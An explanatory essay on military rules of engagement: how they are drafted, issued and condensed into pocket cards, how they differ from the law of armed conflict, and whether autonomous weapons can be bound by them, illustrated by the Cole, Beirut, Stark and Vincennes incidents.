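# Rules of engagement and whether automated weapons can be bound by them

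## What rules of engagement are for

Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority that set the circumstances in which armed forces may use force and the limits on that force. Commanders and their lawyers write them before an operation, and soldiers, sailors and aircrew apply them during it. Unlike the international law of war, they are rules that a government or commander writes for its own forces and can change as the operation changes. Armed forces now field weapons that can engage a target without a person deciding each case, which raises the question of whether, and in what sense, such weapons can be bound by the same orders.

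An incident in 2000 shows how rules of engagement constrain the person who has to apply them. On 12 October, the American destroyer USS Cole was refuelling in the Yemeni harbour of Aden when a small boat came alongside and exploded, killing 17 sailors. Shortly afterwards, Petty Officer John Washak was manning a machine gun at the stern when a second small boat approached. He pointed the gun at it to warn it off. According to The Washington Post's *Sentries on Cole could not have fired*, based on interviews with about 20 of the crew, a senior chief petty officer told him to point it elsewhere. Washak objected because he thought the attack might not be over, and was told, "That's the rules of engagement: No shooting unless we're shot at."

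This is the crew's account, and the Pentagon declined to discuss the rules in force aboard the ship. One of the Cole's officers told the newspaper that the guards could have loaded and fired quickly if the threat had been clearer. The *USS Cole Commission Report* (2001), the US Department of Defense's review of the attack, found the standing rules of engagement for American forces adequate against terrorism and recommended no change to them. A US warship's captain sets the ship's own rules within Navy guidelines, so the Cole's rules may have been narrower than the standing ones. Or the sailors may have had in mind a simpler rule than the written one.

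### Three purposes

The United States defines rules of engagement as directives that set out when forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement with other forces encountered", according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for its lawyers. *Control Through ROE in Military Operations?* (2021), by Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, quotes NATO's wider definition, which also covers the degree and manner of force and "actions which might be construed as provocative". For example, a ship's crew may need permission to point its fire-control radar at an aircraft, even though doing so uses no force.

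*Rules of Engagement*, an unclassified primer by the Canadian naval officer Phillips, divides the purposes of such rules into legal, political and military ones. The US Army chapter uses much the same categories.

The legal purpose of rules of engagement is to turn the law into orders, so that a soldier at a checkpoint does not have to work it out from treaties. In a memorandum on the law of war, Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, advised service members to follow the rules because reviewers had already checked them against that law. The rules also set out the limits of the particular mission. When the UN Security Council authorises an intervention, as it did in Haiti, Bosnia and Libya, its resolution states how much force the mission may use and for what purpose, and the rules have to include those limits. Carswell, writing on how armed forces absorb the law, warns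 that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement.

The political purpose of the rules explains much of what seems odd about them to a ship's crew. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence opinion abroad or to limit escalation. It may have to respect the law of the country that hosts its troops. In a coalition, each member has its own treaty obligations and its own understanding of self-defence, and common rules have to allow for all of them. The Cole's crew sensed these political concerns without anyone explaining them. A sonar technician told the Post that the crew would have been in more trouble for shooting two foreigners than for losing 17 of their own.

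The military purpose of the rules is to keep subordinates within the commander's plan. A commander can use them to hold back a weapon or tactic until it is wanted, or to stop a nervous unit from provoking an opponent into firing first in what the opponent regards as self-defence. Troops on an exercise abroad may be allowed to use force only to defend themselves, so that the exercise does not turn into a combat operation.

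### What the law allows and a rule can forbid

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international law that governs conduct in war. It makes no attempt to produce a fair fight. *Out of the loop*, a legal study of autonomous weapons, describes it as a balance between a state's interest in prosecuting the war effectively and its interest in limiting the harm. For the person planning or carrying out an attack, three principles do most of the work:

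- Distinction. Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

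Under all three, a decision is judged on the information available at the time. A commander who takes proper care but is mistaken has not necessarily broken the law.

Rules of engagement may never permit more force than these legal limits allow, but they quite often restrict force further, according to the foreword to the rules of engagement handbook of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) in Sanremo. Boddens Hosang gives an example in which infantry under fire from a farm building ask for help from a distant battery that cannot see the building. The gunners may lawfully fire if those responsible have verified the target as far as they can, weighed the likely harm to civilians and chosen suitable ammunition. The law does not require anybody to watch the shells land. A commander's directive may still forbid such fire unless the infantry can see the target and direct the guns.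 The reasons are political: the government wants fewer civilian casualties than the law would allow, or fears how they will look. A battery that fired without such an observer would be disobeying the directive, even if it broke no law.

A weapon can therefore comply with the law without complying with its rules of engagement, which are usually more demanding. The rules are also less stable than the law, since a commander can change them overnight.

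### Constraining judgement in advance

A rule of engagement is an attempt to apply the authority of the person who writes it to a decision that someone else will make later. The writer has time to consult lawyers, allies and ministers, but can't know the facts of a situation that hasn't happened yet. When a boat appears in a friendly port, the sailor who sees it knows more of the facts than anyone else will in time to matter, but he has no authority to decide what his country is willing to risk there.

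Where there is time, commanders in the field and those who set their rules can talk. On 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British submarine Conqueror had found the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, and Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward feared that the cruiser and an aircraft carrier were about to catch his task force between them. The rules in force prevented an attack, and submarines took their orders from Fleet headquarters in Britain, not from him. Keleny (2013), in *Sir John 'Sandy' Woodward*, recounts that Woodward sent the order to attack by satellite anyway, to get the rules changed fast. Staff in Britain removed his order from the satellite. The Prime Minister and War Cabinet then approved new rules, which reached Conqueror at 13.30, and the submarine sank the Belgrano about five and a half hours later.

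A destroyer captain facing a ballistic missile has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet during the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. He told CBS, as quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact. Ministers therefore have to put anything they want the captain to consider into the rules, or into the captain's training, before the launch.

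Whoever writes the rules is therefore guessing, and a wrong guess may forbid the shot that would have saved the ship or permit one that kills people who meant no harm. In July 2012 sailors on a US Navy supply vessel off Dubai fired on a small boat approaching at high speed, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others. A Navy investigation concluded that the sailors had acted within their rules of engagement (Star-Advertiser, *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*, 2013). The Post's account of the Cole mentions no attack from the second boat, so the order that angered Washak may have spared the people in it.

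How badly a wrong guess turns out depends partly on the form of the rule. "No shooting unless we're shot at" is a bright-line rule because the sailor can check the condition by looking and listening, and has nothing to weigh. A standard, for which the usual example is "reasonable", leaves the weighing to the person on the spot. The American standing rules of 2005, which the US Army chapter describes as still current in 2020, contain another standard. They permit self-defence against hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent use of force. Under these rules, imminent does not necessarily mean immediate, and whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time".

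A tired sailor can remember a bright-line rule, his superiors can predict what he will do under it, and an investigator can establish afterwards whether he followed it. But it makes no allowance for situations its writer failed to foresee. Under the rule that Washak heard, the attacker gets the first shot, which for a suicide boat is the whole attack. A standard would have let the sentry consider the boat's approach and speed, the behaviour of the men aboard and the explosion a few minutes earlier. Two sentries may judge the same boat differently under a standard, though, and neither can be sure how a court martial will see his decision. Washak told the Post that anyone who had seen something wrong and fired would probably have faced a court martial. People who expect punishment for a wrong judgement will treat a standard as the strictest bright line it could contain. That may be why sentries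 believed that they could not shoot, even though the commission thought the standing rules adequate.

### What it means to bind a weapon

An automated weapon carries out some steps of an engagement, such as detecting, tracking or aiming, by a set procedure and without a crew member performing them. An autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets without further human intervention once it is activated. States have no agreed definition, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) uses essentially this one. Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, already meets it when the crew sets the gun to fire by itself. An operator may well be watching, but Boddens Hosang points out that this is not the same as control, because once such a weapon fires, the operator can only shut it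 down.

Boulanin and colleagues single out two features of these systems. First, the systems use target profiles, which are sets of sensor readings that they treat as targets. Second, their surroundings trigger them, so people can decide to use force further in advance than with other weapons, based on assumptions about what the circumstances will be. The people who set up and activate the weapon will not necessarily know exactly what, where or when it will strike.

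This puts them in nearly the same position as someone drafting rules of engagement, who has the authority but is guessing at the facts. With an ordinary weapon, a sailor decides whether to fire and can notice that the boat is full of fishermen. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that check unless a supervisor has both the time and the information to step in.

The word "bound" also means something different for a machine than for a person. A person can understand an order and choose whether to obey it. Washak understood his, thought it wrong in the circumstances and argued. Woodward sent an order that he knew he was not supposed to send. Either man could have disobeyed outright and answered for it. A rule binds a machine only in the sense that people can build or set the machine to behave as the rule requires. A machine that fires at the wrong boat has not disobeyed anyone. Its designers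 may have made a mistake, its crew may have chosen the wrong settings or the wrong place to switch it on, or an enemy may have fooled its sensors.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes the two senses. The extract in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, from the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The systems themselves must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against adversaries who adapt, and must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A system that cannot do so must break off or obtain further input from its operator.

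A bright-line rule carries over from the first sense to the second fairly easily, provided the sensors can detect its condition. A standard such as "imminent" is harder, because before a machine can conform to it, somebody must either replace the word with speeds, distances and headings, which turns it into a bright-line rule, or judge the situation in person before switching the weapon on.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a weapon's effects to conform to the law. In 2019 states agreed at the United Nations that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, but Boulanin and colleagues find two readings of what that law requires. On the first, it regulates effects, and a military may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements,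 so a machine's users could still breach the law even if the effects of its every shot were lawful. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law, so a government can order that a person decide each case whichever reading is right.

It is less clear whether the existing kind of rule suits the purpose. In *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, Marcinko asks whether fully autonomous systems would need their own rules, separate from those for the people in the same force, and how rules that depend on the situation could be adapted to automated decisions. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic rules can meet the challenge, but expects that armed forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for each type of weapon.

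## How the rules are written, issued and changed

Staff officers usually draft a rule of engagement by taking a numbered sentence from a catalogue, called a compendium, and filling in its blanks. They then send it up the chain of command for approval. Governments generally keep the finished rules for real operations secret, but enough of the catalogues and procedures is public to trace how a rule gets from the compendium to the card a soldier carries.

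### The main documents

American forces operate under the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. The rules are "standing" because they apply to every military operation outside US territory, even one with no rules written for it. When the US Department of Defense (2023) released the 140-page instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, it withheld parts of the text. The core enclosure, on self-defence and declaring a force hostile, is unclassified apart from its appendix. The enclosures on operations at sea, in the air, on land and in space are classified. Another enclosure contains "supplemental measures", numbered options for adapting the standing rules to a mission. No replacement for the 2005 text appears to be public.

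NATO has replaced MC 362/1, its document on rules of engagement, with MC 362/2. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, published in August 2025, refers commanders to MC 362/2 for guidance, whereas the previous edition, *AJP-3*, listed MC 362/1. NATO shared MC 362/1 only with member and partner countries, so outsiders know it mainly from lawyers who quote it.

This secrecy left officers from different countries with no shared material for training together. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is an unclassified compendium written for any country to use. Its rules bind nobody unless a government adopts them. The four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces. The US Naval War College, where the project began, has also published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which has almost the same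 stated purpose, but the International Institute of Humanitarian Law still offers the 2009 text on its *Sanremo handbook on Rules of Engagement* page.

### What silence means

No set of rules can mention every action, so forces need to know whether they may take one that it leaves out. Under default permission, they may do whatever the rules do not forbid. Under default prohibition, they may do only what the rules authorise.

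Cole and colleagues chose to prohibit by default, so if the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The American standing rules, by contrast, are "permissive in nature", and commanders may use "any lawful weapon or tactic available for mission accomplishment" unless it needs approval from above or has been restricted.

The artillery battery in the previous section cannot see the farm building that the infantry want it to hit. If the mission orders do not mention artillery, the battery may not fire under the Sanremo rules, because unobserved indirect fire needs a rule that authorises it. With the same orders, it may fire under the American rules if the attack is lawful and unobserved fire is not reserved to higher authority.

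In both systems, some actions are forbidden unless a rule permits them, and others are allowed unless a rule restricts them. In the Sanremo compendium, artillery fire that an observer can see and correct is lawful without a specific rule, but other artillery fire needs one. In the American system, measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Defense Secretary's approval, while measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force. According to the US Army chapter *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved to the highest authorities generally permit something otherwise forbidden, and those delegated to subordinate commanders all restrict something otherwise allowed. An action therefore stays forbidden if an order omits the measure that would permit it, and stays allowed if the order omits the measure that would restrict it.

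The same American instruction also contains rules for the use of force at home, which reverse the default in the standing rules of engagement. Any weapon or tactic that the domestic rules do not approve needs the Defense Secretary's permission. Soldiers defending American territory on land come under the domestic rules, while pilots on an air defence mission over the same territory come under the standing rules.

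NATO leaves the matter open in the rules-of-engagement paragraphs of its 2025 doctrine.

The default determines what happens when the drafter overlooks something. Under default permission, a unit may do anything the drafter failed to prohibit, even if the government would have wanted to stop it. Under default prohibition, the drafter may leave out something the force needs, and a commander then has to ask for it, which may take longer than the situation allows.

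### The life of a rule

The Sanremo compendium groups its rules into numbered series, with a letter for each option. Series 30 covers attacks in armed conflict, and its rule 30 A permits attack on "declared hostile forces and other military objectives within (SPECIFY area)". A declared hostile force is one that higher authority has named as a lawful target, so troops may attack its members because they belong to it, rather than because of their conduct. "SPECIFY" marks a blank to be filled in. According to Boddens Hosang, the NATO and EU compendia have similar blanks, marked "DESIG".

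Suppose a commander wants to attack an enemy army in a particular valley. His staff write the valley into the first blank and the enemy nation into the blank that defines the hostile force. They then turn to series 31, which covers how troops must identify a target. One option there lists 13 means, including eyesight, thermal imaging, friend-or-foe transponders and the origin and behaviour of a track, and the staff specify how many the troops need, or in what combination. Weapons come under other series, such as 27 for indirect fire and 81 for cluster munitions. If a superior wants to control when the troops use the rule, the staff add a line stating that he retains it. A soldier would think of all this as one permission to attack, but it may take up three or four entries.

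The staff also have a checklist. Every set of rules must cover individual and unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the rule is a prohibition. In an armed conflict, they must add rules on attacking military objectives and on neutrals. They then compare the draft with the tasks in the operation order to see whether the force could carry out its mission under these rules.

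Cole and colleagues recommend a planning cell to develop the rules, led by operations officers and including legal and policy advisers. The lawyer checks the mission's legal basis, the contributing nations' policies, and whether the situation is an armed conflict and, if so, what kind. In the American system, the military lawyer is the "principal assistant" to the operations or plans staff in developing the rules, but the commander remains responsible for them.

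A policy adviser may object to a rule that satisfies the lawyer. The handbook illustrates this with an imaginary force enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander requests two new rules. Rule 20 D would let him use force, up to and including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F would let his ships enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. His superior approves 20 D but refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action.

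A request must include the reason for each rule and the consequences of refusing it. The reply must give the full text of every rule and list all the rules still in force, so that a commander needs to keep only the latest message. The sample reply inadvertently shows why the full text is useful. Its first paragraph authorises "20C", which the force already has, but its second paragraph gives the wording of 20 D, so someone who copied only the number from the first paragraph would have changed nothing.

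The commander then issues an implementation message to his units. He may add restrictions or withhold some of what his superiors authorised, but he may not exceed it. Every level of command below him can narrow the rules again, as may have happened aboard the Cole. American commanders who restrict rules approved by the Defense Secretary must notify him as soon as practicable, so that he can see if the rules have become tighter than he intended.

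Commanders change a rule by going through the same cycle again. In NATO, a commander at any level may request a change, with a justification, but only the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, may authorise it. According to the Army chapter, American rules may be quite fluid in the first days of an operation. To find the current rules, a lawyer may have to consult the standing rules, the enclosure for that type of operation, the regional commander's rules, the mission's own rules and any messages that have changed them since. Somebody also has to enter the changes into an automated weapon's settings, since the weapon cannot read the messages as a ship's captain can.

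### From the order to the pocket card

Information goes missing at each stage. In the Sanremo example, the commander's request describes Bravo's warships harassing his force and Bravo's tolerance of smuggling. The reply reduces this to "interference" with the operation, and the implementation message repeats the shorter version. A captain reading that message learns that he may use deadly force against force used to interfere with the mission, but not what Bravo's warships had been doing when his commander asked for the rule. Knowing this might have helped him recognise the case the rule was meant for.

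Rules of engagement lose the most detail when they are condensed into the soldier's card, a summary that troops can carry. Cole and colleagues provide model cards for self-defence, peace operations and armed conflict, and stress that a card is no substitute for training. The armed conflict card reduces rule 30 A to a list of what the soldier may attack within a named area. It has no line for the means of identification that series 31 may require, or for whether a superior has kept the authority to use the rule, so a soldier could follow the card and still break the rules it summarises.

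The card also simplifies the law. It includes an instruction to "minimize" civilian harm but omits proportionality, under which an attack can be unlawful even if the attacker has reduced the harm as far as possible. A commander or targeting cell will often have considered proportionality before the soldier arrives, but not if the target appears unexpectedly.

All three model cards open with the statement that nothing in their rules limits soldiers' right to act in self-defence. This could be wrong, because Rule 10 A in the same handbook lets higher authority write exceptions to individual self-defence, and American unit commanders may limit it too. The handbook does tell its users to adapt the models to each operation, so a careful staff would catch the contradiction.

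Boddens Hosang notes that some countries call these documents "ROE cards" even though their content differs from the rules. Combat pilots are an exception and normally carry a summary of the actual rules as part of their special instructions for a mission.

### Powers reserved to higher ranks

A retained rule has no effect until the named commander activates it. In the sanctions example, the commander of the operation keeps the authority to approve disabling fire, which is meant to stop a ship without sinking it. His superior keeps the authority to approve boarding ships whose crews do not comply. Either officer can give approval case by case, or in advance for a set period, area or mission. Only approval in advance works for a weapon that fires by itself at incoming missiles.

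Governments reserve some powers for their highest officials. Only the President or the Defense Secretary may authorise American forces to defend designated foreign troops or civilians, and only certain authorities may declare a force hostile.

Commanders also commonly restrict or reserve decisions because of expected civilian harm. Cole and colleagues describe several limits a commander can set that are stricter than the law requires. He can forbid any attack with foreseeable civilian harm, or any attack that his staff expect to injure or kill a specified number of people or members of a specified group, such as children. He can also order his forces to disable certain targets without destroying them. If he sets a numerical limit and reserves larger cases to himself, a local commander may approve strikes whose expected harm is within that limit but must refer any others to him.

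Such a threshold depends on how the staff calculate the number. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) sets out a standard method for estimating collateral damage, the method's limitations, and a process for maintaining a list of places that forces may not strike. An error in the estimate can send a strike to an officer of the wrong rank, who may approve it without realising that it needed a more senior officer's approval.

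The handbook adds that these stricter limits generally do not apply to self-defence. A strike that would need a general's approval in an offensive may therefore need no approval when a unit treats it as self-defence. The US Army chapter warns that the line between offence and self-defence is not always clear and may look different at different levels of command.

### National caveats in a coalition

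Countries that fight together rarely accept identical limits. A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on its own contingent, whatever the common rules allow. Some NATO members do not permit deadly force to protect property, so a commander choosing troops to guard a depot has to consider which country they come from. For this reason, NATO tells contingents to give early notice of their caveats.

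Cole and colleagues suggest that planners collect the differences in a matrix. Their example covers an imaginary four-nation force that stops and searches ships at sea.

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With permission |
| Warning shots | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disabling fire | With permission | No | No | Yes |
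| Searching and detaining people | With permission | No | No | With permission |
| Boarding a ship whose crew complies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Boarding a ship whose crew does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |
| Boarding a ship against opposition | No | No | No | Only if the threat of resistance is low |

Only Nation D can board ships. Nation A could, with permission, fire at a smuggler's ship to stop it, but its sailors would then have to wait for a ship from Nation D to board it. The commander needs to know this before deciding where to station ships. A common set of rules that permitted only what all four nations allow would be simpler, but it would rule out boarding, and the purpose of the operation is to search ships. Cole and colleagues advise negotiating over the differences and, where that fails, telling the other members about them.

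American troops in a coalition follow its rules for carrying out the mission only if the Defense Secretary has ordered them to. Otherwise, they follow the standing American rules. If the coalition's rules on self-defence seem inconsistent with the American ones, commanders refer the question to higher command and follow the American rules in the meantime.

### Why the rules are secret

Armed forces generally classify the rules for a real operation at the same level as the operation plan. When the Department of Defense withheld parts of the standing rules in 2023, it relied on an exemption for military plans, weapons, systems and operations. The concern is that an opponent who knows exactly when a ship may fire can stay just short of that point. NATO says in its 2025 doctrine that adversaries already know its thresholds for using lethal force and deliberately operate below them.

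Secrecy also hinders the people who have to use the rules. Mandsager, the American lawyer who started the Sanremo project, describes officers arriving at the Naval War College with rules from home that they could not discuss with classmates from other countries. Almost everyone who reviewed the handbook still thought real rules had to be classified. The United States leaves the core of its standing rules unclassified partly so that its officers can use it when working out common rules with allies.

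Some parts of the rules must be public to be useful. A navy that wants boats to keep away from its ships must announce the distance. The Sanremo handbook includes model notices that a navy can use to ask approaching vessels to make radio contact and, for an exclusion zone, to warn that entering without authorisation may lead to deadly force. A fisherman can learn from such a notice where the danger begins, but not what combination of speed, heading and silence would lead the captain to shoot.

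After a shooting, outsiders without access to the rules of engagement cannot tell whether a sailor or an automated weapon complied with them. They have to rely on an investigation by someone who has access.

### The parts of a rule

Rules of engagement have to settle the same seven questions, however the compendia number them. Some of the answers may come from another rule, the operation order or the law.

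| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Where the Sanremo system deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which units may act | The addressees of the implementation message, and the matrix of national differences |
| Whom | Which force, group or vessel they may act against | The blanks in rule 30 A that define a hostile force |
| Where | The area in which they may act | The area blank in rule 30 A, and series 50 on places that units may or may not enter |
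| When | The circumstances or period in which they may act | Series 10 to 13 on self-defence, and the "situations" blank in rule 27 B on artillery |
| With what | Which weapons or degree of force they may use | Series 20 on deadly and non-deadly force, and separate series for particular weapons |
| On whose authority | Whether a superior must approve | The line stating who retains a rule |
| How sure | What the attacker must establish about the target | Series 31 on identification |

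Soldiers usually call the last of these positive identification, meaning how certain the rules require an attacker to be that a target is what he thinks it is. Series 31 prescribes means of identification, such as eyesight alone or eyesight plus two other sources, rather than a degree of certainty. It leaves the person using them to decide whether what he sees is clear enough. A drafter can copy the list of sensors into an automated weapon's settings, but would still have to choose how strong a reading from each one counts as identification.

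The effect of an omission also depends on what the drafter leaves out. Under default prohibition, troops may not take an action that the rules don't mention. Identification is a condition on an action, so if the drafter omits it, the rules still permit troops to attack, but without that condition. The legal duty to do what is feasible to verify the target still applies, and trained soldiers will often check from habit. An automated weapon will check only if its designers or crew have provided for it. Cole and colleagues tell drafters to consider series 31 together with series 30, but they do not make series 31 compulsory and omit it from their lists of suggested rules for land and maritime operations.

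## Deciding that someone is about to attack

Outside open war, identifying an aircraft or truck often does not settle whether to fire on it, because it belongs to people whom the force is not fighting. The decision then depends on what those people are about to do.

### Status and conduct

American forces may fire on a target because of its status or its conduct. They may attack members of a declared hostile force on status alone, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds. According to the US Army chapter *Rules of Engagement*, civilian and paramilitary forces and terrorists can be declared hostile, as well as armies. American forces may fire on anyone else only because of conduct, which means either a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or a show of hostile intent.

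To judge hostile intent, a soldier has to predict from behaviour and context what someone will do in the next few seconds or minutes, and that person may not know that anyone is watching. A soldier can also get status wrong, but the evidence for status concerns something that is already true, such as which air force owns an aircraft, and a hostile act has already happened. No sensor measures intent. A radar measures range, bearing, height and speed, and somebody has to decide whether these indicate an attack.

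### Indicators and warnings

Every sign that someone is about to attack has an innocent explanation as well as a hostile one. Two official inquiries show what evidence sailors and guards have when they must decide which it is. They are the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), on the cruiser USS Vincennes, and the report of the DoD Commission (1983) on the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

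| Indicator | Why it suggests an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft heads straight for the ship | An attacker has to get within range | The ship is under an air route |
| It took off from a military airfield | Fighters are based there | Airliners use the same runway |
| It sends a military transponder code | Airliners don't carry that equipment | The signal came from another aircraft |
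| It descends and speeds up | Attack runs often look like this | The pilot is changing height for ordinary reasons |
| It does not answer the radio | An attacker has nothing to say | The pilot is not listening, or does not know the call is for him |
| A boat turns towards the ship | Rockets and suicide bombs need short range | The crew is fishing, or curious |
| A vehicle speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores signals to stop | A truck bomb has to reach its target | The driver has not seen or understood the signal |

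The absence of an indicator, such as a radar signal, may not rule out an attack. Iran's Maverick missiles were guided by television, so an aircraft carrying them could attack without switching on a radar.

Where there is time, forces warn before they shoot. Instructions for American ships in the Persian Gulf in 1988 told captains not to stop after one step. If a contact did not answer the radio, they were to do something else to get its attention:

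1. lock on with fire-control radar
2. turn the ship so that its weapons could bear
3. fire flares
4. flash signal lamps or searchlights
5. train the guns on the contact
6. fire warning shots.

If the contact still kept coming and the captain judged an attack imminent, he was to defend his ship. The instructions read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

These warnings give an innocent person the chance to turn away. They also produce evidence, since someone who keeps coming through flares and warning shots is more likely to mean harm. But a lack of response is evidence only if an innocent person would notice the warning and react. A fisherman can see a flare, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a radar lock, and a briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf said that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency.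 A captain should therefore have expected no response to either kind of warning, whether the aircraft was an airliner or an attacker.

Under the standing American rules of 2005, forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they are not required to. They do not have to respond in kind, and may use more intensity than the attacker did, as long as they do not go beyond what a decisive response needs.

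### Beirut, 1983

On 23 October 1983 a truck drove through the wire around the US Marine compound at Beirut airport, entered the lobby of the headquarters building and exploded with the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT. The bomb killed 241 American servicemen.

The marines had arrived a year earlier as part of a multinational force supporting the Lebanese government, and their rules suited a city that was then fairly friendly. The rules defined a hostile act essentially as someone firing or launching a weapon, and allowed force against a "hostile threat" without defining one. After a bomb destroyed the US embassy in April 1983, headquarters in Europe wrote additional rules for the marines guarding the embassy's new offices, under which an attempt to breach a barrier counted as a hostile act. Those marines carried a Blue Card, while the marines at the airport carried a White Card, which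 required them to keep a magazine in the weapon but no round in the chamber. Their commander had sentries at some interior posts keep the magazine out too, because he feared an accidental shot would hurt a civilian.

One of those sentries heard the truck run over the wire and immediately suspected a bomb. He inserted a magazine, chambered a round, raised his rifle and aimed, but the truck was already inside the building. Witnesses put its speed at more than 35 miles an hour. At 35 miles an hour, a truck covers the 330 feet from the roadway to the building in six to seven seconds.

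The sentry read the driver's intent correctly but still could not act on it. The DoD Commission concluded that the two cards had conditioned the marines at the airport to react less aggressively than those at the embassy. After the bombing, the marines asked for permission to fire on civilian vehicles that approached at speed and ignored signals to stop. Headquarters replied that the self-defence rules had always allowed this. Like the sentries on the Cole 17 years later, the marines had mistaken a standard for a bright-line rule. The Commission put much of the blame on the rules, which it thought should define hostile acts and intent to suit the place where troops serve.

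A quicker shot might not have prevented the disaster. The Commission believed that the bomb would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had exploded on the roadway.

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The ship's radar operators continuously tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter as it changed course several times, coming closer each time. About thirty miles away it turned towards the ship, and less than five minutes later the first of two Exocet missiles hit. The attack killed 37 of the crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with parts withheld.

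The officer in charge of the Stark's operations room had assumed that the Mirage would fly past, no closer than 11 nautical miles. That distance offered little safety, since an Exocet had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. His team was preparing to collect data for the required report on the encounter. The weapons control officer's position was empty, and the technician who operated the fire-control radar had left on personal business. Nobody locked that radar on to the aircraft until seconds before impact. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and the ship fired nothing.

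The assumption had some basis. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Even if each hit came from a separate mission, about seven in eight missions ended without one. Iraq was also not fighting the United States. Iraq said that the pilot thought he had fired on an Iranian ship and that he had heard neither of two radioed warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*.

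Sharp found that the rules of engagement were sufficient for the Stark to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". The captain and the weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules that made clear they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after that attack, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard.

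The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share. Within about three minutes, an operator picked up a single reply on a military transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. Word spread through the operations room that the aircraft was an F-14. The crew began radio warnings when it was about 40 nautical miles away and told the ship's superior that they meant to fire at 20 unless it turned away. At 20 miles Captain Will Rogers held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away, seven minutes after the ship first detected it.

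The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar data and weapons control, had recorded everything its sensors picked up. Department of Defense investigators compared those recordings with what the crew had believed.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb from take-off to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly in the last moments |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, as in an attack |
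| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles off the centre line | Turned off its route towards the ship |
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code, so an F-14 |

The military reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from that distance, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless he moved it by hand. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor could not find the flight in the published schedule, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the airliner was running late.

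The error about height is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude, but a small read-out at each console gave the correct figure. A petty officer nevertheless called out that the aircraft was descending, and the officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own read-out. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who are convinced that an attack is coming misperceive data that contradict it. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the airliner's track number with another aircraft's.

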